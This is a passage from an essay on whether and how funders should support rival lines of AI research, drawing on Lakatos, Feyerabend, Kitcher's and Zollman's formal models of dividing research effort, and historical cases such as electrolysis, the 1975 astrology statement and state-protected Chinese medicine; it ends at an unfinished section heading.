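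The condition is hard to apply to agent foundations, which makes few predictions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a version that Lakatos had for work that isn't empirical. The example is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. Solving some of the subproblems led him to further problems, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. Lakatos didn't mind researchers changing their problem if the new one was more interesting. He called a program degenerating when its researchers solved less interesting problems, and in the extreme case only problems that they had created themselves along the way.

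A funder could apply this to work on FairBot, the program that searches for proofs. A result about time-limited searches would bring the model closer to real programs, but one about an exotic set of axioms might interest only people who already study FairBot. The funder doesn't need to require experiments to see which kind of result a group has been producing.

Lakatos never settled how long researchers may reasonably stay with a degenerating program, and Feyerabend challenged him on this. If funders cut off degenerating programs, they will end some that would have recovered. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programs, not advising anyone what to do about them. Feyerabend replied that a standard under which nobody ever has to stop is hardly different from "anything goes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no counterargument in Lakatos's surviving letters and treats the problem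 as open.

It also describes an embarrassing appraisal from 1974, when Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's collaboration, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported that younger generations in fourteen countries were scoring far higher than their parents or grandparents had, a rise that heredity couldn't explain.

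A defender's best reply is that leniency can have conditions even if it has no deadline. Lakatos thought researchers could honestly stay with a degenerating program as long as they kept its record public, including the predictions that failed. A funder would still have to decide when to stop, but would know the program's record when deciding.

Lakatos's leniency toward new research programs extends easily to the normal-technology view, which Narayanan and Kapoor set out only in 2025. On an alignment forum, that view also faces the kind of powerful, established rival Lakatos had in mind. He accused Marxists of explaining every failed prediction after the event. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to avoid doing the same, and so would alignment researchers who keep postponing the predicted date of a catastrophe. AI ethics draws on older traditions and already has results, so only new lines of work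 within it need this kind of patience.

Fringe claims are often new, because anyone can propose one at any time. Lakatos wouldn't exclude them for being unpopular, since he thought a statement could have scientific value "even if it is unbelievable and nobody believes in it". But, like Feyerabend in 1964, he would expect whoever proposes such a claim to develop it.

### No systems to test

Shimi compares alignment to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Nobody can collect data on the patients or try a drug on them. The argument from missing feedback runs:

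1. The AI systems that alignment researchers worry about don't exist yet.
2. Nobody can therefore test a claim about them directly.
3. Waiting until somebody can may mean waiting until it is too late.

Researchers should therefore judge the work by other means for now, instead of rejecting it for lack of direct tests.

Shimi looks for those means in theoretical computer science, where researchers often show that a problem is hard by showing that an easier one is. Someone who can't run five kilometers can't run a marathon. Similarly, if designers can't specify even a fixed goal precisely enough for a powerful AI system, they won't manage it for human wishes that keep changing. A critic can challenge this argument without an experiment by giving a reason to doubt that the fixed goal is the easier case, which Shimi acknowledges is disputed.

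The lack of tests also means that researchers have to examine their assumptions much more carefully. An engineer can often leave some of the assumptions behind a bridge's design unexamined if the bridge stands. Some tests are possible on today's language models, but alignment researchers disagree about whether these models can teach them a great deal about later systems or almost nothing. The lack of tests also becomes a weaker excuse for speculative work as AI improves.

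The same excuse covers forecasts about the 2040s by people who see AI as a normal technology. It doesn't cover their claims about how fast companies are adopting AI now, or alignment researchers' claims about current models. AI ethics researchers mostly don't need it, except when they warn about something like a future concentration of power.

The argument has strange results for fringe claims, because it excuses a lack of evidence only when a claim can't be tested. Someone who believes that chatbots relay messages from the dead has no excuse, since they can ask one for a fact that only the dead person knew. The belief that a future machine will resurrect the dead is fully excused because it can't be tested at all. The defender can fairly reply that the argument only removes an objection and was never meant to show that a claim has merit. But then agent foundations needs a positive reason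 too, and the usual one is the size of the danger.

### High stakes

1. Advanced AI might kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity.
2. The chance of this isn't negligible.
3. Speculative research might reduce it slightly.
4. Even a slight reduction in the chance of so large a loss is worth more than the research costs.

A funder should therefore support the research even if it will probably fail. In symbols, the expected benefit is

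p × r × L,

where p is the chance of catastrophe, r is the fraction of that chance that the research removes, and L is the loss. Suppose p is 10%, r is one in ten thousand and L is eight billion lives. The expected benefit is then 80,000 lives. A critic who puts p at one in a million and accepts the other figures gets less than one life.

The argument thus favors alignment only if people already accept something close to the alignment researchers' estimate of p, which is much of what the camps disagree about. People who see AI as a normal technology can also cite the damage that drastic interventions might do, and AI ethics researchers can cite harms whose probability is one because they have already happened.

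The best reply is that nobody has to share the alignment researchers' confidence, since someone who puts p at only 1% still gets a figure of 8,000 lives. The reply is good, but the other camps can use it too. An alignment researcher who gives the normal-technology view a 20% chance of being right should take seriously the damage that a mistaken emergency policy would do in that case. If the argument rests on uncertainty, it extends to every camp that can point to a serious loss, but if it rests on one camp's confidence, it is a direct defense of that camp's work.

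A critic can also accept p but question r. Large stakes favor whatever reduces the danger most, which might be experiments, better computer security or new laws. The demand for experimental results is largely a request for evidence about r. Defenders can answer that nobody has measured r for the alternatives either, and that a tiny r is enough when L is so large. This argument would justify some money for agent foundations, but it doesn't show that agent foundations should get more than other work with a tiny r.

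Fringe claims cause more trouble, because anyone can make up the size of the loss, L. Suppose a man writes that ten trillion future minds will suffer unless a laboratory deletes a certain file, which would be a greater loss than human extinction. If every probability above zero counts, he can make his cause outrank all others by increasing the number of minds. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

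One answer is that p should shrink as the claimed loss grows, unless the claimant can explain how the loss would come about. Without an explanation, deleting the file is just as likely to cause the suffering, and the two possibilities cancel. Alignment researchers do have an explanation, in which a very capable system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly, and many of them don't think the probability is tiny. That distinguishes them from the man with the file. But this answer sets a minimum standard of evidence for p, and normal-technology authors may hold the AI catastrophe to the same standard.

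High stakes are a reason to study more ideas, but also to be slower to rely on any one of them, because mistakes do more harm. For example, a company that trusts a faulty theorem about when its AI is safe could cause the disaster it wanted to prevent.

### How far the four arguments reach

The table considers only whether each argument supports pursuing a view, not whether anyone should believe it or base policy on it.

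| Argument | Normal-technology view | AI ethics | Fringe claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Yes, if the funder is unsure what the main danger from AI is. | Partly, because the doubt is about how to rank the harms, not whether they exist. | Barely, because each has a tiny chance of being right and there are too many to support. |
| Youth | Yes, because its authors set it out only in 2025 and are still developing it. | Only for new lines of work, because the field has older roots and plenty of results. | Only while the author keeps producing versions that say more than the last. |
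| Missing feedback | Yes for forecasts about coming decades, but not for claims about adoption today. | Mostly no, because researchers can study systems already in use. | Yes for any claim about future machines, however silly, but not for claims that somebody can check now. |
| High stakes | Yes, if one counts the damage that mistaken emergency measures could do. | Yes, if harms that are certain count alongside larger ones that are only possible. | Only if the author can explain how the loss would happen, since anyone can name a huge one. |

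All four arguments extend to the normal-technology view in some form. An alignment researcher who relies on them but excludes that view needs a separate reason to limit pluralism, such as the one Shimi gives.

### Shimi's limit

Shimi's reason depends on his four levels of variety in research. At the individual level, one researcher or tradition combines many methods. His example is archaeologists who studied two men thrown in the fifth century into a burning pit in the Maya city of Tikal. To reconstruct the sacrifice, they used the state of the bones, isotopes that showed where the men came from, colonial reports, oral narratives, buildings and images.

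At the approach level, researchers attack the same version of a problem in different ways, as chemists did with electrolysis. At the operationalization level, they differ in how they make the problem precise. Nineteenth-century chemists knew that water contains eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If water is HO, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom, and if it is H₂O, sixteen times. Chemists therefore couldn't work out either the formula or the atomic weights without already knowing the other. Different groups defined atoms by weight, by the volume of gases or by what could replace what in a compound. By the 1860s they had combined several of these systems and largely agreed. In alignment, one operationalization assumes that dangerous AI will resemble today's machine learning, and another assumes that it will resemble a brain.

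Shimi couldn't think of a case in the history of science where variety at the last level, in the problem itself, had helped.

He uses a geometric picture to explain when each kind of variety is useful. A problem is a space with many dimensions, where evidence is concentrated in some places and thinly scattered in others. An operationalization is a way of looking at the space that leaves out most of the dimensions, so it makes some evidence easy to see and hides the rest. One researcher needs many methods when the evidence within reach is scattered. A field needs many approaches when there is more than one place to look for evidence, and many operationalizations when several views of the space are reasonably productive. Working on a different problem means moving to another space, which helps only if the evidence there bears on the original problem.

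Shimi calls these criteria tentative. They are hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows which research will be productive before doing it, but they are more useful than general praise of variety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on scientific pluralism notes that endorsing plurality in general means little until someone specifies what kind of plurality they mean.

Shimi would limit pluralism to rival solutions because he worries, sensibly, that researchers will otherwise drift to easier problems. Any group with a shared purpose can, on principle, turn away work that doesn't serve it. A cancer institute can turn away a good arthritis researcher without being narrow-minded, and an alignment group can turn away research on other problems. By the same principle, an AI ethics group that wants to help people whom AI is harming now can turn away agent foundations research.

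Shimi thinks variety in problems is fine for general progress but not when people "need to solve a specific problem or die". Authors who see AI as a normal technology dispute that people are in that situation. They argue that there is much less to find in this area than he thinks, which is different from switching to an easier problem. His four levels have no obvious place for them, and a funder concerned with AI's whole future who excludes them on his grounds has assumed an answer to the question they raise.

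His criterion also admits more research than his conclusion suggests, because evidence about another problem counts if it bears on the original one. For example, a study of how quickly hospitals notice and correct faulty AI systems bears on whether people could correct a dangerous one in time. A hiring system that favors men because its designers trained it to imitate past decisions is a small, existing case of a machine pursuing a badly specified goal. Researchers with different aims can also study the same thing without either group being mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of climate modelers, who use different kinds of simulation for global averages and for regional change.

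Shimi could still reply that once a funder supports several problems, attention will drift to the easy ones. A funder can prevent much of this drift by giving each problem its own budget. Alignment researchers would then apply his limit within their budget, and someone outside all the camps would have to decide the size of that budget.

Shimi also tried to create more variety within alignment. In 2022 he ran Refine, a three-month program at the AI company Conjecture that paid five people to develop research agendas radically different from existing ones. According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), none had done so by the end. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first. All five said they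 would highly recommend the program.

Conjecture's account of why Refine missed its target begins with recruitment. Refine advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, where many people already think alignment is the problem to solve, and the applicants were much alike. Conjecture admits there was no chance of ending up with a linguist or a sociologist. It also blames the selection process and the teaching, and five people are too few to show why Refine missed its target.

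## Formal models of how a research community should divide its effort

A funder who wants to hedge between approaches has to decide how many researchers each one gets. The philosopher Philip Kitcher turned this into a mathematical problem in 1990, and others have since built computer simulations of scientific communities. Researchers can use these models to calculate how low an approach's chance of success must be before nobody should work on it.

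### Kitcher's model

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) begins with a fable about chemistry in 1787. One morning the evidence favors the old phlogiston theory of burning over Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the numbers. If all chemists follow the evidence perfectly, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and all abandon it once the news has spread. Kitcher thinks anyone in charge of the chemists would call this a bad use of them. With the theories so close, it would be better if some chemists were slower to see which was ahead.

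One reply is that chemists can all believe the better-supported theory while some of them pursue the other. Kitcher finds this incomplete, because someone who only wants to hold true beliefs has no reason to work on a theory she thinks is probably false. She has a reason if she cares about what the whole community finds out, or if she stands to gain in some other way.

For the mathematics, Kitcher imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays have the better chance, so everyone uses them, and "They are still working on the problem." He supposes that a method with n workers succeeds with probability

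q(1 − e^(−kn)),

where q is the chance it would have with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly it responds to extra ones. Each new worker adds less than the last. Kitcher also assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods can't both work. If N workers are available, the best number for the better method, A, is

n_A = (kN + ln q_A − ln q_B) / 2k,

and the weaker method, B, should get somebody whenever ln q_A − ln q_B is less than kN.

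### Twenty researchers and two programs

Suppose twenty alignment researchers can work on program A, experiments on language models, or program B, agent foundations, and at most one of the programs is sound. Let k be 1/5, so that five researchers give a program about 63% of its full chance and ten give it about 86%. Let q_A be 0.6 and q_B be 0.1. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

The formula gives n_A = (4 + ln 6)/0.4, or about 14.5, which leaves 5.5 researchers for B. Program A is six times as likely to be sound but gets less than three times as many people. The twentieth researcher on A would raise the chance of success by about a quarter of a percentage point, but working alone on B would raise it by 1.8 points. The chance that somebody succeeds is 58.9% with everyone on A and 63.3% with fourteen on A and six on B.

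The model assigns B no researchers if q_B is below 0.6 × e^(−4), or about 0.011. A program with a 2% chance still gets one or two of the twenty researchers, but the two-page proof about deception gets none if its chance is one in ten thousand. The model therefore supports assigning researchers to some unlikely rivals, but not to every fringe claim.

The cutoff depends on the size of the field and on whether both programs might work. With fifty researchers instead of twenty, it falls to about one in 37,000, so a large field can support less plausible ideas, although all of those ideas would have to share the few researchers available. If both programs might work and their chances are independent, B's share drops from 5.5 researchers to about 3.5 and the cutoff rises to about 0.027, because some of B's successes would duplicate A's.

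Kitcher also considers a curve on which a program achieves little until it has a critical mass of researchers. If each program needs ten researchers to reach its full chance of success, a funder with twenty should split them evenly. If each needs all twenty, everyone should work on A. On this curve, one researcher in a program that needs ten gives it less than 3% of its full chance. A defender of agent foundations who wants a handful of salaries therefore has to argue that a handful of people can make meaningful progress.

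### Whose probabilities

An agent foundations researcher may well think the estimates should be reversed, with 0.1 for experiments and 0.6 for agent foundations. The formula then assigns 5.5 people to experiments and 14.5 to agent foundations. The table shows the chance that somebody succeeds under each camp's estimates.

| Researchers on A and B | If the experimenters' estimates are right | If the agent foundations estimates are right |
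|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 59% | 10% |
| 14 and 6 | 63% | 51% |
| 10 and 10 | 61% | 61% |
| 6 and 14 | 51% | 63% |
| 0 and 20 | 10% | 59% |

Each camp loses less than three percentage points under an even split, by its own estimates, and is protected in case the other camp is right. This supports the pluralist defense, because two camps that disagree sharply can still accept the same compromise.

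The argument for dividing effort works because each camp gives the other a 10% chance. If the experimenters give agent foundations a 0.5% chance, the formula assigns nobody to it, which matches their existing view. Averaging the camps' estimates avoids this, but the average is easy to distort. Suppose the author of the two-page proof counts as one of three camps and is certain that the proof is right. The average probability that it is right is then at least one third, and the formula assigns several researchers to it.

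### Prizes and deadlines

Since no central authority assigns scientists to research programs, Kitcher asks which programs they would choose if each wanted to win a prize for solving the problem. He assumes that everyone working on the successful method is equally likely to get the prize. In some cases this selfishness serves the community well, because a less crowded method can offer each person a better chance of winning.

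Competition for credit doesn't help B in the example with twenty researchers. If everyone is on A, each has about a 2.9% chance of the prize. The first person to switch to B would have only a 1.8% chance, so nobody switches, although the community would gain if someone did. Somebody would switch only if q_B were above about 0.16. Competition for credit therefore protects fairly plausible rivals, and anything less plausible needs a funder or a researcher with another motive. Kitcher mentions perseverance and personal loyalties. Conviction also works. Altair does agent foundations because he thinks people have to do it, and that fills a place on B whether or not he cares about variety.

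Kitcher treats the choice between two rival theories separately. If exactly one is true, he finds that splitting the community is better when

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the two theories, and p is the chance that the true one overcomes its present difficulties if enough people work on it. The value of having had everyone work on the true theory from the start is u₁, and the smaller value of settling the question after a split is u₂. Suppose u₂ is half of u₁. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, splitting is better when p is above 0.4, but if they are 0.8 and 0.2, splitting is never better.

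A researcher who expects dangerous AI within a few years should set u₂ low, because a late answer is worth little. Urgency therefore weakens the case for working on several theories at once. Alignment researchers often argue both that time is short and that their field needs room for slow theories, and in this model the first claim counts against the second.

### Scientists who learn from each other

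The researchers in Kitcher's model know the probabilities of success from the start. Zollman's 2007 paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, uses a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to study researchers who must learn them.

In his first example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think it is probably better, so only they try it. The new treatment is better, but each trial has a 40% chance of a misleading result, so there is a 16% chance that both mislead. If that happens and all four researchers hear both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 0.46, and everyone uses the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen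 only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

The simulations repeat this on a larger scale. The old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the researchers know only that the new one is either 0.1 percentage points better or 0.1 points worse. They start with random opinions, and in each round they give the treatment they prefer to 1,000 patients. They then use Bayes's rule to update their opinions based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. A run ends when everyone has given up on the new treatment or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

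Zollman ran this 10,000 times for each of several networks. In a ring, each researcher hears from two neighbors. A wheel is a ring in which one researcher is also linked to everybody. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. The ring was the most reliable at every size, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. In reruns with ten researchers, those in the ring found the better treatment about 97% of the time, compared with about 89% in the complete network. Zollman also tested every possible network of six people. These groups found the better treatment between 80% and 90% of the time, and those with fewer links tended to do best but took much longer.

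An unlucky result in a ring network misleads only a few people, and the others keep collecting data. In a 2010 version of the model, strong initial opinions had the same effect, because one bad trial couldn't shift them. But groups that combined very strong opinions with few links often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. Groups benefit from transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many methods for improving teamwork succeed in this way. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that these methods can do harm if they delay agreement on a theory that works.

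This argument protects the candidates in a different order from the other arguments. The group loses the new treatment only because people who stop using it also stop producing results about it. Agent foundations is in that position, since nobody will prove more theorems about FairBot if its researchers leave. So is much of AI ethics, because a biased hiring system may go unnoticed unless somebody audits it. But companies and statistical agencies will keep collecting data on how quickly businesses adopt AI, whatever researchers believe, because they collect it for other reasons. A community that wrongly dismissed the normal-technology view would therefore probably get a chance to correct itself.

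Dissenters help the group here for the same reason as in Feyerabend's argument: they produce results that might change other people's minds.

### How often isolation helps

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations under many more conditions. Zollman had reported that the ring beat the complete network no matter how much better the new treatment was. The new simulations showed that with ten researchers, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank when researchers treated more patients per round or when the group was large. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rate of 50.1% for the new treatment, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring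 was right 100% of the time and took 1,977.

Limiting communication therefore helps only when the learning problem is hard, which in these models means few researchers, little data and two options that are nearly equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network do better than the ring in this model, but in most conditions the ring was only slower. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, where researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse, full communication can be better. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, Zollman agrees that a network's structure has no simple relation to what its members come to believe.

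Agent foundations may be one of the hard cases because it has few researchers and very little data. Nobody knows whether it and its competitors are nearly equal in merit. If one of them is far better, the simulations suggest that a community with enough data will find out without special protection for dissenters. The models give very little support to fringe claims, because most of those are quick to refute, whereas a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between two treatments is hard to detect.

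The need for transient diversity held up in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. They think there are better ways to get it than keeping researchers ignorant of each other's work, such as having some who stubbornly keep investigating both options, or requiring more data before anyone abandons a theory. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI safety and AI ethics, as separate communities, can pursue independent lines of inquiry, but the two communities could also read each other's results and still work on different things. An alignment forum that keeps critics out therefore can't easily defend the exclusion as a way to preserve variety.

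### Researchers who never change their minds

In the models described so far, every researcher reports honestly. In 2015 Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added a researcher who only wants to persuade the others, such as a scientist whose sponsor sells the old treatment. This researcher never changes sides and produces results that favor the sponsor. One such researcher can keep the rest from ever settling on the truth. Rosenstock and colleagues report that groups with more links between researchers do better in this model, the reverse of Zollman's result.

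The numbers from the four-researcher example show why. An honest trial of the better treatment favors it 60% of the time and counts against it 40% of the time, so on average it is only weak evidence in favor. A paid researcher reports a result against it every time. If the others take those reports at face value, it takes five honest trials per round to cancel them out. In a ring, the paid researcher's neighbors each hear the results of at most two honest trials per round, their own and one other, so they will drift toward the wrong answer. In a complete network of ten, everyone can hear the results of nine honest trials and will drift toward the right answer if enough people are still running trials.

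Holman and Bruner also explored letting researchers choose whom to trust. This can help, but in a field divided into camps, each camp may decide that its critics are the biased ones.

Stubbornness does little damage by itself. A researcher who will never give up on agent foundations, but who reports honestly when a line of work fails, gives everyone else data they wouldn't otherwise have. Results are damaging when they would have been the same whatever the facts were. A community can therefore tolerate stubborn people in any camp as long as it can check what they report. An AI company could fund research that finds its products harmless, or research that makes them sound uniquely powerful, and the same check should apply to both.

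### Whether anyone can know the probabilities

Kitcher's formula needs a value for q_B before anyone has done the work, so it assumes that people can predict, with reasonable accuracy, what future research will find. Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend’s well-ordered science*, calls this assumption the projection postulate. He also finds it in two later models, one by Michael Strevens and one by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon. To his knowledge, the 2010 version of Zollman's model doesn't need it.

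One of two objections Shaw takes from Feyerabend is that scientists often revive abandoned ideas, so an idea's value depends on the period over which it is judged. In 1910 a funder would have classified research on the radiation of hot bodies as work on quantum mechanics. That research later became essential to understanding climate change, which no funder could have planned for. If nobody can say what a program will be worth in fifty years, a low estimate of its worth in five is a poor reason to end it, unless people urgently need an answer within five years.

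The other objection is that any method for making such predictions relies on assumptions about how the world works, which later research may overturn. Shaw thinks this argument has limits. He ends his paper by considering whether funders should use a lottery.

Kitcher anticipated part of this objection. He replied that scientists already have a rough sense of when a method is getting too much or too little attention, and that his probabilities only idealize it. The arithmetic partly supports him. In the example with twenty researchers, halving or doubling q_B shifts fewer than two people between methods, because the formula uses the logarithm of q_B. A tenfold error shifts almost six, which is more than B's whole share. Rough estimates are good enough for a funder who can tell 5% from 20%, but it is doubtful that anyone can do even this for a theory of machines that don't exist yet.

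Shaw's objection is a problem for everyone who uses these models. It removes the experimenters' grounds for giving agent foundations half a percent, and also the grounds for giving the two-page proof one chance in ten thousand. A funder can still reject the proof by finding the error in it, which requires no forecast. Shaw allows that urgency can justify using forecasts to direct some of the money, but not all of it. Alignment researchers who say that a catastrophe may be close are claiming that their case is urgent, so they have to accept forecasts of which research will pay off in time.

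### Rivals who want something else

In all these models, the researchers share a goal. Kitcher's chemists all want to find the structure of one molecule, and Zollman's researchers all want to find the treatment that works more often. Kitcher's general statement of the problem allows each scientist a different goal for the community, but he then supposes the goals are identical, because otherwise the problem "only becomes more complicated." He does not settle how much effort each field should get or how much of its resources a society should spend on knowledge at all, leaving both questions to later work.

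The models therefore have the same limit as hedging. A funder can use them to divide researchers between experiments and agent foundations, but not between alignment research and the normal-technology view or AI ethics. The funder has no single chance of success to maximize when one side thinks the other's success would be worth little.

As Shaw describes it, Strevens's model also includes a formula for separate goods, such as curing cancer and discovering a particle. It multiplies each program's chance of success by the value of succeeding and adds the results. In the example with twenty researchers, this would replace q_A and q_B with the probabilities multiplied by those values. Someone who thinks that fair hiring matters a hundred times less than preventing human extinction, and that the two kinds of research are equally likely to succeed, would then assign nobody to hiring, while someone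 who thinks the extinction scenario is a fantasy would assign everybody to it. The formula works the same way for both people, so a funder would need other grounds for deciding which of them to believe.

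## Historical cases of protected outsiders and manufactured doubt

The formal models need probabilities that nobody has measured, so people on all sides often argue from history instead. Defenders of speculative work point to ideas that experts once laughed at and now accept. Critics can cite the tobacco companies, which spent decades asking the public to keep an open mind about whether cigarettes were harmful.

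### Electrolysis without an agreed theory

In 1800 William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle ran a current from Alessandro Volta's new battery through water and got hydrogen and oxygen. This looked like proof of Lavoisier's claim that water is a compound of the two gases. But in his first paper on the experiment, Nicholson pointed out a difficulty. The hydrogen came off at the wire from the battery's negative pole and the oxygen at the other wire, which could be inches away. If electricity was splitting single molecules of water, both gases should have appeared in the same place.

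In the lecture *Water*, Chang (2012) calls this the distance problem. Some chemists thought that electricity carried one part of the molecule unseen to the other wire. Theodor Grotthuss imagined a chain of water molecules between the wires. The negative wire pulls hydrogen from the nearest molecule, the oxygen left behind takes hydrogen from the next one, and this repeats along the chain until the last oxygen is released at the other wire. Neither idea convinced everyone.

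Johann Wilhelm Ritter thought water was an element that combined with negative electricity to make hydrogen and with positive electricity to make oxygen, so nothing was being split. This solved the distance problem, because the two electricities enter the water in different places. By then most chemists followed Lavoisier and dismissed the idea, but according to Chang's chapter *Electrolysis* (2012), nobody conclusively refuted it at the time.

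Electrochemists worked for most of a century without agreeing on how a current could split a molecule when its parts appeared at two separate wires. They standardized their experiments anyway, and several theoretical systems each made contributions that the others couldn't. In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius proposed that the liquid contains charged particles, or ions, before anyone switches on the current. The negative wire picks up hydrogen ions and the positive wire picks up the others, so no molecule has to come apart across the gap between the wires. Chang argues that Arrhenius needed three earlier systems: Jöns Jacob Berzelius had supplied the charged particles, Michael Faraday had weakened the habit of explaining everything by electrostatic attraction, and Rudolf Clausius had suggested that molecules sometimes come apart on their own. Chang thinks Arrhenius couldn't have reached his theory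 by that route if chemists had settled on one system early.

He might have reached it by another route. The chemists also tolerated only those who agreed that water was a compound, and they excluded Ritter, who didn't. Ritter was wrong and the ionic theory arrived without him, so the case is good evidence for tolerating rival solutions but not for tolerating people who reject the problem. Normal-technology authors are in roughly Ritter's position on an alignment forum, because they look at the same AI systems as everyone else there but reject the forum's premise.

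Agent foundations doesn't fit the electrochemistry case very well either. Every electrochemist, including Ritter, could run a current through water and see what happened. They had plenty of experiments but hadn't agreed on a theory to explain them. Agent foundations has theorems, but almost no experiments.

### 186 scientists against astrology

In the autumn of 1975, the magazine *The Humanist* published a one-page statement against astrology, with two supporting articles. 186 scientists, including 18 Nobel laureates, signed the statement. Feyerabend attacked it in *Science in a Free Society*, asking why the scientists needed 186 signatures if they had arguments. He even preferred the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a fifteenth-century manual on witchcraft, to the statement, because its authors knew their opponents' views and argued against them. Gayton reproduces most of this passage in *Science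 v. Astrology; Knowledge v. Superstition?*.

Some of Feyerabend's complaints were about science. The astronomer Bart Bok had written that the walls of a delivery room protect a newborn from many kinds of radiation. Feyerabend replied with published experiments in which oysters, carried inland and kept in the dark, went on opening and closing with the tides and gradually adjusted to their new location. Later researchers doubted some of the work he cited, and showing that oysters sense the moon would do little to support horoscopes. But he was right that the signatories hadn't addressed this research.

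His defense of astrology didn't extend to the way most astrologers practice it. Astrology and Science, a website that reviews research on the subject, quotes his view that astrology's ideas had become "a reservoir of naive rules and phrases suited to impress the ignorant." Astrologers did no research with these ideas. By the standard he had set for cranks in 1964, both the astrologers and the signatories failed.

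Feyerabend also reported that some of the laureates had refused a BBC interview because they had never studied astrology. In Kidd's version, in Ambrosio and Kidd, one laureate gave the interview and admitted there to never having studied it. The story has evidently changed in the retelling, so it is weak evidence, but the complaint doesn't depend on it. People with no sympathy for astrology made similar complaints. Brown notes that the astronomer Carl Sagan objected to the statement's content in a letter to the magazine. *Astrology*, an editorial in the journal *Philosophy*, called belief in astrology a mistake but compared the statement's tone to a church's anathema.

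In *Why did Feyerabend Defend Astrology?*, Kidd (2017) argues that the real issue is integrity, and that scientists who want the public to trust them should keep to their own standards when they address the public. Kidd also considers a defense of the scientists who signed the statement against astrology, drawn from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In 1950 Immanuel Velikovsky published a book claiming that the solar system had undergone upheavals within recorded history, and many scientists dismissed it without investigating. Polanyi thought they were right to, because training gives scientists a sense of what is plausible that they can't fully put into words, and without that sense they would waste their lives on bad ideas.

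Polanyi's defense justifies ignoring a claim better than it justifies condemning one publicly. Someone who ignores astrology only decides how to spend their own time, but someone who signs a statement against it asks strangers to trust their judgment. An alignment researcher may therefore skip *AI as normal technology*, but should read it before telling a newspaper that it is dangerous nonsense. Likewise, an AI ethics scholar should learn some logic before saying the same about agent foundations.

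Testing a claim can take a lot of work. One of the articles published with the statement attacked Michel and Françoise Gauquelin, French researchers who claimed that champion athletes were born unusually often when Mars had just risen or just passed its highest point. The claim was testable, and skeptics in the United States and France spent about twenty years testing it. An early check seemed to favor the Gauquelins, but later samples of American and French athletes didn't show the effect.

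### A tradition with the state behind it

Feyerabend's favorite example of useful outside interference came from China. In the early twentieth century, Chinese reformers who admired Western science wanted to abolish traditional medicine. In the 1950s the Communist Party ordered hospitals and medical schools to teach and study it. Feyerabend acknowledged the party's political motives, including a wish to control experts. He still approved, because the order preserved a second tradition that scientifically trained doctors would have let die, and he believed that later research had vindicated it. Shaw's *Feyerabend, funding, and the freedom of science* (2021) shows how heavily Feyerabend relied on this case in arguing against leaving scientists to run science.

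The discovery of the malaria drug artemisinin is the best evidence for Feyerabend's view. In 1967 the Chinese government began a secret project to find malaria drugs, and the chemist Tu Youyou's team searched old medical texts and tested about 380 extracts from some 200 herbs. Sweet wormwood gave inconsistent results. Tu then reread a fourth-century recipe that called for soaking the plant in water and wringing out the juice, and she guessed that heating destroyed the active ingredient. She extracted it at a low temperature and obtained artemisinin, which has since saved millions of lives.

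The old text supplied a lead that chemists might have missed, much as the kinetic theory helped physicists see what to look for in Brownian motion. But tests on infected animals and then on patients showed that the drug worked, and the traditional theory of disease played no part in those tests. The party's order also protected traditional remedies that did badly when researchers examined them, including some that contain aristolochic acid, which causes kidney failure and cancer.

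State protection of traditional Chinese medicine also became dangerous for critics. *The Chinese Medicine Gestapo* (2018), a post on a skeptic's blog, describes the arrest of Tan Qindong, an anesthesiologist in Guangzhou who wrote an article criticizing a popular remedy. He spent almost 100 days in jail after the manufacturer complained, and the company dropped its civil suit after he apologized. The China Project's *Will people get locked up for ‘defaming’ traditional Chinese medicine?* reports that rules later proposed by health officials in Beijing alarmed legal experts. *Traditional Chinese medicine works* (Peng and Chen, 2021) describes how the argument over whether traditional remedies worked became political on Chinese social media when the government promoted them for COVID-19.

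Feyerabend's own argument implies that traditional medicine lost its claim to this kind of protection once the state could punish critics of that medicine. A funder or government can pay for a neglected line of AI research from any camp without shielding it from criticism.

### Doubt as a product

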